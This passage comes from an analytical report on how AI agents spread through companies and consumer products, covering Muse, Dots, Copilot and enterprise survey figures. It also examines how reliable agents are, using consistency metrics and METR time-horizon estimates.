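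Agents for one narrow job have a clearer record. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, sells recruiters an agent that searches for candidates. Recruiters at more than 20,000 companies were using its AI hiring tools in July, and 25,000 customers were using what Microsoft called its agentic hiring products in October. The *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* includes a claim that recruiters with the agent find applicants worth interviewing 33% faster and review 83% fewer profiles. Customers have little to connect because LinkedIn already holds the profiles, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes because the recruiter still decides whom to interview. The drop in profiles reviewed is harder to judge because a recruiter can't easily notice a good candidate the agent left out.

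### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send email and book travel, on 8 September 2026. Forty-three days later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of adopters use it daily, according to Zuckerberg, and that shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. The two countries have about 380 million inhabitants, so Muse reached between 2% and 3% of them in that time, which is very fast for a product that asks for access to people's accounts.

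Fewer people used Muse regularly than had set it up. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a briefing The Information published within weeks of the launch, cited internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. If these counts are from about the same date as Zuckerberg's, around 60% of the people who had set up Muse did not use it in a given week, and fewer than 1% of people in the two countries prompted it weekly.

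An account total can keep rising while a product loses users, because most people set up an account once and few delete it. Suppose a million people set up a free agent every week, and 70% of them never return after the first week. After six weeks, the company can announce 6 million accounts. In that sixth week, 2.5 million people use the agent, of whom a million are new and 1.5 million stayed from earlier weeks. If nobody new signs up in the seventh week, the number of users falls to 1.8 million, but the company still has 6 million accounts.

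Meta's daily figure suggests that people return to Muse more often than that. A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million daily users, which would be more than 60% of everyone who used Muse in a week. Few new products bring back so many of their weekly users every day. Muse may be an exception, but the weekly counts may also be older, from when Muse had fewer accounts, or Meta may count someone as a user on a day when they only read a suggestion. Muse offers ideas without waiting for a request, so using it is hard to distinguish from receiving its notifications.

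ChatGPT Agent had about as many weekly users near its launch as Muse has, and lost most of them within months. Muse has some advantages over it. Muse is free unless a customer wants more computing or better models, and Meta can promote it to Facebook and Instagram users. But six weeks is too short to show whether Muse will keep its users, since ChatGPT Agent would have looked like a success at the same age.

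OpenAI's Dots started with a much smaller group. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman said that Dots need a lot of computing and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use them. More efficient models have since let the company add Dots to the $20 plan at no extra charge. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are now available in Europe and are on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise. These releases show when people got access, but not how many use Dots. A future count of Dots "users" will be hard to compare with Muse's if it includes every employee whose company kept the default setting.

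### One task: closing the monthly accounts

At the end of each month, an accountant makes sure that a firm's records match what it earned and spent. The work is repetitive and done almost entirely on a screen, so it looks ideal for an agent. Suppose a firm with 300 employees buys an agent to do it.

A finance agent first needs access to read bank statements, purchase orders and supplier emails, and to write entries in the ledger. Different people control these systems, and each has to agree. To prevent fraud, many firms also forbid the same person to enter and approve a payment, so an agent with the finance team's combined access would break the firm's own rules. Software companies are working on this. Microsoft lets agents take more than 650,000 actions in Dynamics 365, its business software, under the same permissions and audit trails as human users. That gives the agent safe access, but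 somebody at the firm still has to decide which actions it may take.

The next obstacle is that nobody has written down the whole procedure. One supplier always bills two months late, so the accountant estimates the cost from last year's invoice. The accountant splits another supplier's bill between two departments because their managers agreed to that in 2022. A new employee would learn these rules by asking, or by making a mistake. An agent needs someone to notice that a rule exists and tell it. Microsoft has set up a division that will place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers to help build AI systems around the customers' work. In the year before the division launched, the company tested the approach on just over 330 projects for 164 customers. These numbers are tiny compared with 30 million seats, which suggests that fitting agents to a firm's procedures is much slower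 than selling it licences.

The firm then has to check whether the result is right. Accounting software automatically rejects any entry whose debits and credits aren't equal. Somewhat like a compiler, it catches entries that break the rules, but if the agent records a laptop as travel expenses, the books still balance. Comparing the totals with last month's would reveal only large mistakes. Often the only way to be sure is to ask the person who bought the laptop.

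Some of an agent's mistakes are harder to reverse than others. An accountant can delete a draft entry in seconds and cancel a posted one with a correcting entry. Money sent to the wrong supplier is harder to get back, and a firm that has already given faulty accounts to its bank may have to explain the error and issue new ones. A sensible firm would therefore let the agent prepare drafts but require a person to approve payments and final accounts.

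When people check an agent's work, the share of work it does doesn't show how much time it saves. Suppose closing a firm's accounts used to take 40 hours, and an agent now does 30 hours' worth of that work, which an accountant spends 12 hours checking. The agent does three quarters of the work, but the firm saves only 18 hours, or 45%. If checking took 30 hours, the firm would save nothing, but its usage log would look the same.

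Shopping avoids most of these problems, which may be why it is Muse's most popular use. Buyers don't need anyone else's permission to spend the money, can see on the order page whether the agent chose the right thing, and can usually return it. Booking a trip is harder because a cheap ticket may be non-refundable and the traveller may have preferences the agent doesn't know. OpenAI handles part of the risk by having the agent ask for approval. In its example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund only after the user agrees.

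Unlike most coding agents, personal agents need access to other companies' websites. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for how a customer's agent should deal with a business's agent. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption among businesses that fear losing their direct relationship with customers. A shop that refuses agents can prevent Muse from completing an order, however capable the underlying model is.

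### Slower, or harder to see

The evidence on office and personal agents is thinner than the evidence on coding agents, because outsiders cannot count the work directly. Microsoft says agents now open more than a third of all pull requests on GitHub, and researchers can check such a claim against public projects. No public site holds people's spreadsheets or expense claims, so nobody can calculate the same share for them. The available evidence comes mostly from sellers, often gives growth rates without the starting figures, and rarely separates the work of agents from that of assistants.

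The available figures exaggerate the gap between coding agents and office agents because they measure different units. At least 22% of established GitHub projects had used a coding agent by February 2026, while about 6.5% of Microsoft 365 seats had Copilot in July. The GitHub figure counts whole projects, but each Copilot seat covers one person. The share of Microsoft's business customers with at least one Copilot seat is almost certainly far above 6.5%, though Microsoft doesn't publish it.

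OpenAI's products allow a fairer comparison, since both ran on ChatGPT accounts and both have counts of weekly users. ChatGPT Agent, for general tasks, fell below a million weekly users within months of its July 2025 launch. Codex, the coding agent OpenAI had launched two months earlier, had about 8 million a year later. This is decent evidence that general-purpose agents spread more slowly than coding agents in 2025, and weren't just less visible. The comparison is imperfect because the Codex count is from 2026, when the models were better.

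The case is weaker for 2026. Muse gained millions of weekly users within weeks, and Copilot's seats were growing proportionally about as fast as coding agents had on GitHub. Millward reports that Amy Hood, finance chief of Microsoft, which sells to both office customers and programmers, expects office customers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have. But office workers could resist that way of paying and still use agents through an ordinary subscription. The GitHub sample passed 22% nine months after Claude Code's general release. Cowork will reach that age in March 2027, when the two can be compared at equal ages.

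## What company surveys count as deployment

Because sellers' figures are hard to compare, forecasters often turn to surveys of the companies that buy agents, but these surveys disagree even more. Cisco's *Agentic AI is here. It's time for security to catch up* (2026) reported that 5% of the networking and security company's customers had agents in production. *The state of agentic AI in 2026* (2026), from CrewAI, which sells software for building and managing agents, reported that 65% of large companies were already using them.

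Both figures could be accurate. A pilot is a limited trial, and production means use in a company's real work, but many firms are somewhere between the two. Whether they count as users depends on the survey question and on who answers it.

### McKinsey's survey

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

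| Use of agents | Large organisations, 2025 | Large organisations, 2026 | Smaller organisations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| None | 30% | 27% | 41% |

Among large organisations in 2026, 40% were scaling agents, but the figure rises to 73% if trials count as deployment. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) included trials in its headline figure, reporting that 62% of all respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Including trials also affects the trend. Among large organisations, the share using agents at all, even in trials, rose only from 70% to 73%, while the share of those users that were scaling agents rose from 39% to 55%.

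McKinsey defined an agent as an AI system that takes real-world actions and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. It asked about each business function separately, so one department is enough to put a company in the 40%. The report doesn't define "scaling", so managers might use the word for either an agent that a whole division relies on or a trial that is spreading from one office to three.

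Use within any single function is much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. When McKinsey asked about types of tool instead of functions, about two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, roughly double the share for software engineering. At large organisations, the share was 31%. The gap may exist because some coding agents are used in IT departments, or because some respondents do not think of a coding tool as an agent.

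McKinsey's 40% figure is also only loosely the share of large firms that are scaling agents, because the survey counted people rather than companies. Two colleagues can answer for the same company, and a manager in one division of a huge company may not know what the other divisions are doing. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for differences in response rates between countries but not for differences between people who chose to reply and those who didn't.

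The rise from 27% to 40% is more trustworthy than either figure alone. In 2026, 595 respondents from large organisations answered the question. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise. McKinsey also rechecked its findings on changes in staff numbers using only the 552 people in the full survey who had taken part in 2025. The results were similar, which suggests that the two years' samples are comparable.

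### How many pilots reach production

*State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), by the consulting firm Deloitte, has a widely used figure on pilots. In August and September 2025, Deloitte asked 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries what percentage of their AI experiments had gone into production. A quarter said 40% or more.

In Deloitte's survey, a quarter of companies had moved at least 40% of their experiments into production, which doesn't mean that a quarter of all experiments reached production. The average share per company could be anywhere from 10% to almost 55%. It would be 10% if that quarter had moved exactly 40% of their experiments and the other companies had moved none. It would be almost 55% if that quarter had moved all of theirs and the others had moved just under 40%.

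The question covered all AI experiments, so the answers don't give a separate rate for agents. The sample also includes only companies that already had at least one AI system in daily use, which leaves out those whose experiments had all failed.

Any snapshot of this kind also counts recent pilots as if they had failed. Suppose companies start 100 pilots one July and 200 the next, and half of all pilots go into production exactly a year after they start. A survey in December of the second year would find 50 of the 300 pilots in production, a success rate of 17%, although the true rate is 50%. A better measure would follow each pilot from its start date, but none of these surveys does so.

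ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) tracks individual uses of AI, which are a better unit for measuring deployment than companies. It found that 31% of the uses it studied had reached full production in 2025, twice the share in its 2024 study. But these were uses that companies had prioritised, which probably reached production more often than the rest, and they also covered AI in general, not agents specifically.

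Deloitte gives a plausible explanation for why pilots stall. A small team can run a pilot in a few months on cleaned-up data, isolated from the company's other systems. Production requires connecting the agent to those systems and adding security reviews, compliance checks and monitoring. Deloitte says a project planned for three months can take 18, but doesn't say how often that happens. If such delays are common, putting an agent into production could easily take a company longer than the few months that most agents now take to go from demonstration to open access.

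Companies expected to move faster. In Deloitte's survey, 54% of respondents thought they would have 40% of their experiments in production within three to six months, or by about March 2026. Such expectations deserve some scepticism. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

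Deloitte also asked about agents directly, and 23% of respondents said their company used them at least moderately. The other 77% includes companies with minimal use and companies with none, so counting minimal use would have produced a higher figure.

### Cisco's 5% and 19%

Cisco's 5% comes from a survey of senior IT and security leaders among its own customers. Respondents placed their company at one of five stages: no plans (15%), early experimentation, pilots, limited production tests, or production (5%). The three middle stages account for between 22% and 30% each. Together with production, they make up the 85% that Cisco describes as experimenting with or adopting agents.

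A company running "limited production tests" may already have an agent doing real work for one team. If those companies counted as in production, the figure would rise from 5% to between 27% and 35%. A Cisco blog post makes the strict standard clear by describing the 5% as companies with agents in "broad production". The company's press release, Cisco (2026), drops the word "broad" and contrasts the 5% with the 85%. The release announced products for securing agents, and 59% of the survey's respondents had called security the biggest barrier to adoption. Cisco did not publish the number of respondents in any of the three documents.

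In another Cisco survey, the share was almost four times as high. For *The Race to Agentic AI*, the research firm Omdia questioned 650 executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees in September 2025, and 19% of the companies had agents in production. Cisco published the 5% figure about five months later, so timing could explain the difference only if companies were abandoning agents in large numbers.

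Omdia's 19% is higher than Cisco's 5% partly because Omdia surveyed only companies that were using agents, piloting them or planning a pilot within a year. If 15% of companies have no plans, as in Cisco's customer survey, including them would lower the 19% to about 16%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between having an agent in production and having agents in *broad* production. Strike48, a seller of security software, asked 100 security leaders whether they had agents in production for at least one use, and 36% said yes. With 100 respondents, that figure could be off by nine points even if the sample were random, but it suggests that caution among security staff is unlikely to be the only reason for Cisco's 5%.

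### Who asks and who answers

CrewAI's survey covered 500 senior executives at organisations with more than 5,000 employees and over $100 million in revenue. Its 65% figure is not implausible by itself, since 73% of respondents at large organisations in McKinsey's survey reported some use of agents, including experiments.

The rest of CrewAI's results suggest that its respondents were unusually keen on agents. Every respondent planned to expand their use of agents in 2026, and none reported zero benefit. If even one in 100 such companies had no plans to expand, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The adoption figures are also inconsistent. Although 65% said they were already using agents, 81% said they had fully adopted them or were scaling them across teams. A company can't scale something it doesn't use, so either different groups answered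 the two questions or respondents interpreted them differently.

CrewAI also reports that organisations had automated an average of 31% of their workflows with agents. This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding, several months later, that no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single function. McKinsey's sample includes small firms, but they can't account for all of the difference.

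Companies that publish surveys can benefit from high or low deployment figures, depending on what they sell. CrewAI sells a platform for running agents, and can use a high figure to persuade potential customers that their competitors are ahead. Cisco sells protection for agents, so a low figure supports its argument that companies need better security before they can deploy agents more widely. Either company could get a figure that suits it without altering any answers, through its choice of sample, question and headline.

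### One company in several surveys

Suppose a retailer has 6,000 employees and $2 billion in revenue. It has one live agent, which answers customers' questions about orders for one of its five brands. It is also piloting agents in finance, recruitment and sales. The same manager answers every survey for the company.

| Survey question | The retailer's answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025: at least experimenting with agents? | Yes | In the 62% |
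| McKinsey, 2026: scaling in at least one function? | Depends on what the manager means by scaling | In the 40%, or in the 33% piloting or experimenting |
| Deloitte: at least 40% of AI experiments in production? | No, one in four | Outside the 25% |
| Deloitte: at least moderate use of agents? | Probably not | Outside the 23% |
| Cisco's customers: which stage? | Probably limited production tests | In the 85%, outside the 5% |
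| Cisco and Omdia: agents in production? | Yes | In the 19% |
| CrewAI: already using agents? | Yes | In the 65% |

The retailer counts as a user of agents in some rows and as having barely started in others, though its use of agents is the same in every row. None of the answers would change if the live agent handled 90% of that brand's questions instead of 2%, except perhaps the one about moderate use. These surveys mostly measure how many companies use agents and give little information about how much each company uses them.

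The retailer might now close the finance and recruitment pilots because they weren't working. If its manager includes them in the count, one in four of its experiments is in production, as before. If the manager counts only current projects, the figure rises to one in two, and the retailer joins Deloitte's successful 25% without deploying anything new.

Some publishers count pilots and production use together. PYMNTS (2026), a payments news and research company, defines "active deployment" as piloting or full use, so the retailer would have qualified before any of its agents went live. A survey by the research firm Gartner (2025) found that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting agents or had implemented them. Without separate figures for the two stages, a forecaster can't tell how many companies depend on agents.

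### Do most agent projects fail?

*The GenAI Divide* (2025) is the source of the most quoted failure figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report is by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

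The report found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into production. One in four organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The other 95% is often cited as the share of pilots that fail, but it includes the 80% of organisations that never ran one. More organisations, about 40%, had deployed general-purpose chatbots.

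The report also defined success strictly, as a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit according to a tool's users or their managers. A company that had never measured the effect could be counted as a failure even if its tool was saving money. Critics also objected that the sample was small and that the report recommended the kind of agents NANDA was working on. If the 5% is based on the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. The study covered generative AI in the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

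Other surveys of returns give very different results. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, and about 80% said agents had already delivered a measurable return for their organisations. Anthropic sells the models that run many agents, and technical leaders may be judging projects they chose themselves. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Eighty percent of those who used AI at work said it had made them personally more productive. A company could therefore accurately report that AI had helped its staff but had no effect on its profits.

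The McKinsey figures are the most useful of these for judging whether wider deployment brings larger returns. Between 2025 and 2026, large organisations became much more likely to scale agents, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit didn't change. The effect may take longer than a year to appear, as it did with electric motors in factories.

The other well-known claim is a June forecast by Gartner (2025) that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The announcement gives no method for reaching 40%. Its only survey data come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which covered how much their organisations had invested in agents but not whether they had cancelled any projects. Nineteen percent said they had made significant investments and 42%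 conservative ones, while 8% had made none and 31% were waiting or unsure.

It will be hard to tell whether the forecast came true. Gartner doesn't say whether it means only projects already running in June 2025 or also those started later, or how long a project must be stalled before it counts as cancelled. The figure also needs to be compared with the cancellation rate for other software projects, since companies always cancel some of those. The retailer above has now closed two of its four agent projects, a cancellation rate of 50%, but it still has a working support agent. A company that tries several agents cheaply and keeps the best one will cancel most of its projects on purpose.

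Gartner's case had some basis at the time. It warned that sellers were relabelling chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. Customers who bought relabelled chatbots would have good reason to cancel. But Gartner also argued that the models then available weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. It made that judgement before the release of the late-2025 models, which many programmers considered a turning point for coding agents.

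In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. Both forecasts can be right if many projects fail but the surviving ones spread widely. Quoting only the 40% figure makes a forecast about wasted projects look like a forecast about whether agents will succeed.

### Official statistics and change over time

Government surveys avoid some of these problems because statisticians draw the sample from a register of businesses and have nothing to sell. For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. When the Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By August 2025 the share was close to 10%.

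In McKinsey's survey that year, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. The Census question was narrower, since a business that used AI only to write job adverts could reasonably answer no. Company size explains more of the gap. The Bureau counts every business once, and most are tiny, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

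A survey's estimate of AI use can depend heavily on how many respondents work for large businesses. Suppose an economy has 990 small businesses, of which 5% use AI, and 10 large ones, of which 70% do. Less than 6% of all businesses use AI, but if 36% of the people answering a survey work for the large ones, about 28% of respondents will report that their business uses it. The first figure is right for the typical business, though the second may be closer to the typical worker's experience because large businesses employ so many people.

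The Census series has two drawbacks for tracking agents. Its question covers AI of every kind, so a shop that uses a chatbot counts the same as one that lets an agent order its stock. And in late 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to AI use in any business function, so the earlier and later figures don't form a single trend.

The questions in private surveys also change. McKinsey has asked about AI since 2017 and has defined use in four successive ways: AI in a core part of the business or at scale, AI built into at least one process or product, adoption in at least one function, and regular use in at least one function. Only the figures for 2025 and 2026 use the last definition. Deloitte's questions on agents would be even more misleading as a series. In one report, 26% of respondents said they were exploring the development of agents to a large or very large extent, and in the next,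 23% said they were using agents at least moderately. Companies had moved from exploring agents to using them, but the two figures would show a decline if read as a trend.

Among the company surveys, McKinsey's share of large organisations scaling agents is the best measure to follow because it separates trials from wider use and covers two years. Two data points are still very few, though, and "scaling" could come to mean something more demanding as agents become common. ISG's share of AI uses in full production would complement it if ISG reported agents separately. Cisco's 5% could also become useful if the company asked similar customers about the same five stages again, because those stages separate limited tests from both pilots and full production.

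## How reliably agents repeat a success

A company can accurately report that it has an agent in production even if the agent gets one job in five wrong. Whether staff can stop watching the agent depends on how often it fails and whether it fails on the same jobs each time. An average score can't measure reliability, which includes consistency across repeated runs and under changed conditions.

### Two agents that both average 80%

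Suppose a firm tests two agents many times on each of 100 office tasks, and both average an 80% success rate. Agent A always succeeds on 80 of the tasks and never on the other 20, while Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every task.

If the firm needs a task done correctly five days in a row, Agent A can do that for 80 of the 100 tasks, while Agent B has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of doing it for any given task. The firm can give A the 80 tasks it does well and leave the other 20 to people. It can't divide the work that way with B, because any of B's results might be wrong.

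B is the better agent if somebody can easily recognise a correct result. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts is above 99.9% on every task, while A will fail its 20 bad tasks however often the firm retries them. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance of succeeding in all k attempts pass^k. A demonstration chosen as the best of several runs shows something like pass@k, but unsupervised daily use requires a high pass^k.

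Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference between agents like A and B with a consistency score:

consistency = the mean, over all tasks, of (2p - 1)^2

Here p is the agent's success rate on one task. Agent A's p is either 1 or 0, and both values give a score of 1, so its consistency is 1. Agent B's p is always 0.8, so its consistency is 0.6^2, or 0.36. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0. An agent that always failed would score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the average success rate.

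Estimating p from a few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, as in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, Agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because the runs will sometimes agree by luck.

### Fifteen models over two years

Consistency of outcome is one of 12 metrics in the paper, which borrows its four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

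| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
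| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks could report 80% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help its user decide which results to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

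Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, then with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool faults. Finally, they asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

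Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second run of a task they had already solved. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

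Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer of the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled tool faults well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

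The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. They acknowledge several other limits. The two benchmarks cover few of the tasks people give to agents, and the τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Each benchmark used a single harness, so a better one might change the results. A language model judged the safety violations and could be wrong. The researchers also turned off random variation in the models' output where possible, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

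An agent can also become much more useful while its outcome consistency barely improves or even falls. If its success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, it completes five times as many tasks, but its consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that point. Their results are good evidence that higher average scores don't automatically bring reliability, but weaker evidence that agents have barely become more dependable, since people care about the number of failures as well as their pattern.

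### From a 50% success rate to 99%

METR's time horizons measure how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, but the agent often finishes them much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

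Few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so the horizon at a higher success rate matters more for deployment. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of all one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks. The horizon at any success rate p is

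T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For a model with a 27-hour horizon, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's 80% horizons for earlier models provide a check on the formula. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper, those for GPT-5 from a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR (2026).

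| Model | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | 3.9 hours |

All three models fall short of the prediction, Opus 4.6 by a factor of more than three. Ord has since abandoned the assumption. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37.

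One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents fail the hard ones early, so those that get through the first hour are mostly working on easier tasks and fail less often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains some evidence for this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was at least 0.67, more like Agent A than Agent B. The true score may be lower, because METR runs each task only about six to eight times, and an agent with a 90% success rate on a task would pass every run about half the time.

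If failures are concentrated in certain tasks, horizons at high success rates are shorter than the half-life formula predicts. The difference depends on the curve chosen. The table below applies four curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. METR uses a logistic curve, whose slope shows how quickly success falls with task length. The two logistic rows use the slopes implied by two of the models above.

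| Assumption | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8 hours | 3 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Logistic, slope of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2.4 hours | About 35 minutes | About half a minute |

The 80% estimates differ by a factor of less than four, but the 99% estimates by a factor of more than 40. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work would require, are "deeply uncertain", and that the data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a grading mistake, even a perfect agent would score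 only 99%.

The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 may also be too low. The logistic curve gives a capable model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, but real models occasionally do fail them, and a few such failures flatten the curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR also found that its predictions for unseen tasks were best when all models' curves had the same slope. The gap between 50% and 80% horizons may therefore not be widening as much as the three models' results suggest.

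The 50% horizon itself is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. In that range, requiring a slightly higher success rate can shorten the horizon a great deal.

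### Results from companies' own work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a computer can grade most of them, whereas office work often depends on other people and on things nobody wrote down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests graded it.

Tests on real work suggest that this matters for the newest models too. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The result covers only one research organisation, and a model could miss that standard and still do much of the work well.

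OpenAI published success rates for agents used inside the company in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A manager can hand over much of the checking to agents but little of the complex inference coding, and averaging the two success rates would hide that difference.

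Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimated that by September 2026, METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from general benchmark scores, and it is far too high given METR's actual results, in which the best public models reach 27 hours only at 50% success. The range of 2.4 to 8.7 hours calculated above gives a gap of 12 to 43 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, for example because it lacked permission to use a system. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are like that, no agent can reach 80% success at any length. But an employer has to deal with those failures too, so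 the internal figures are still a better guide to deployment at OpenAI than METR's are.

### The march of nines

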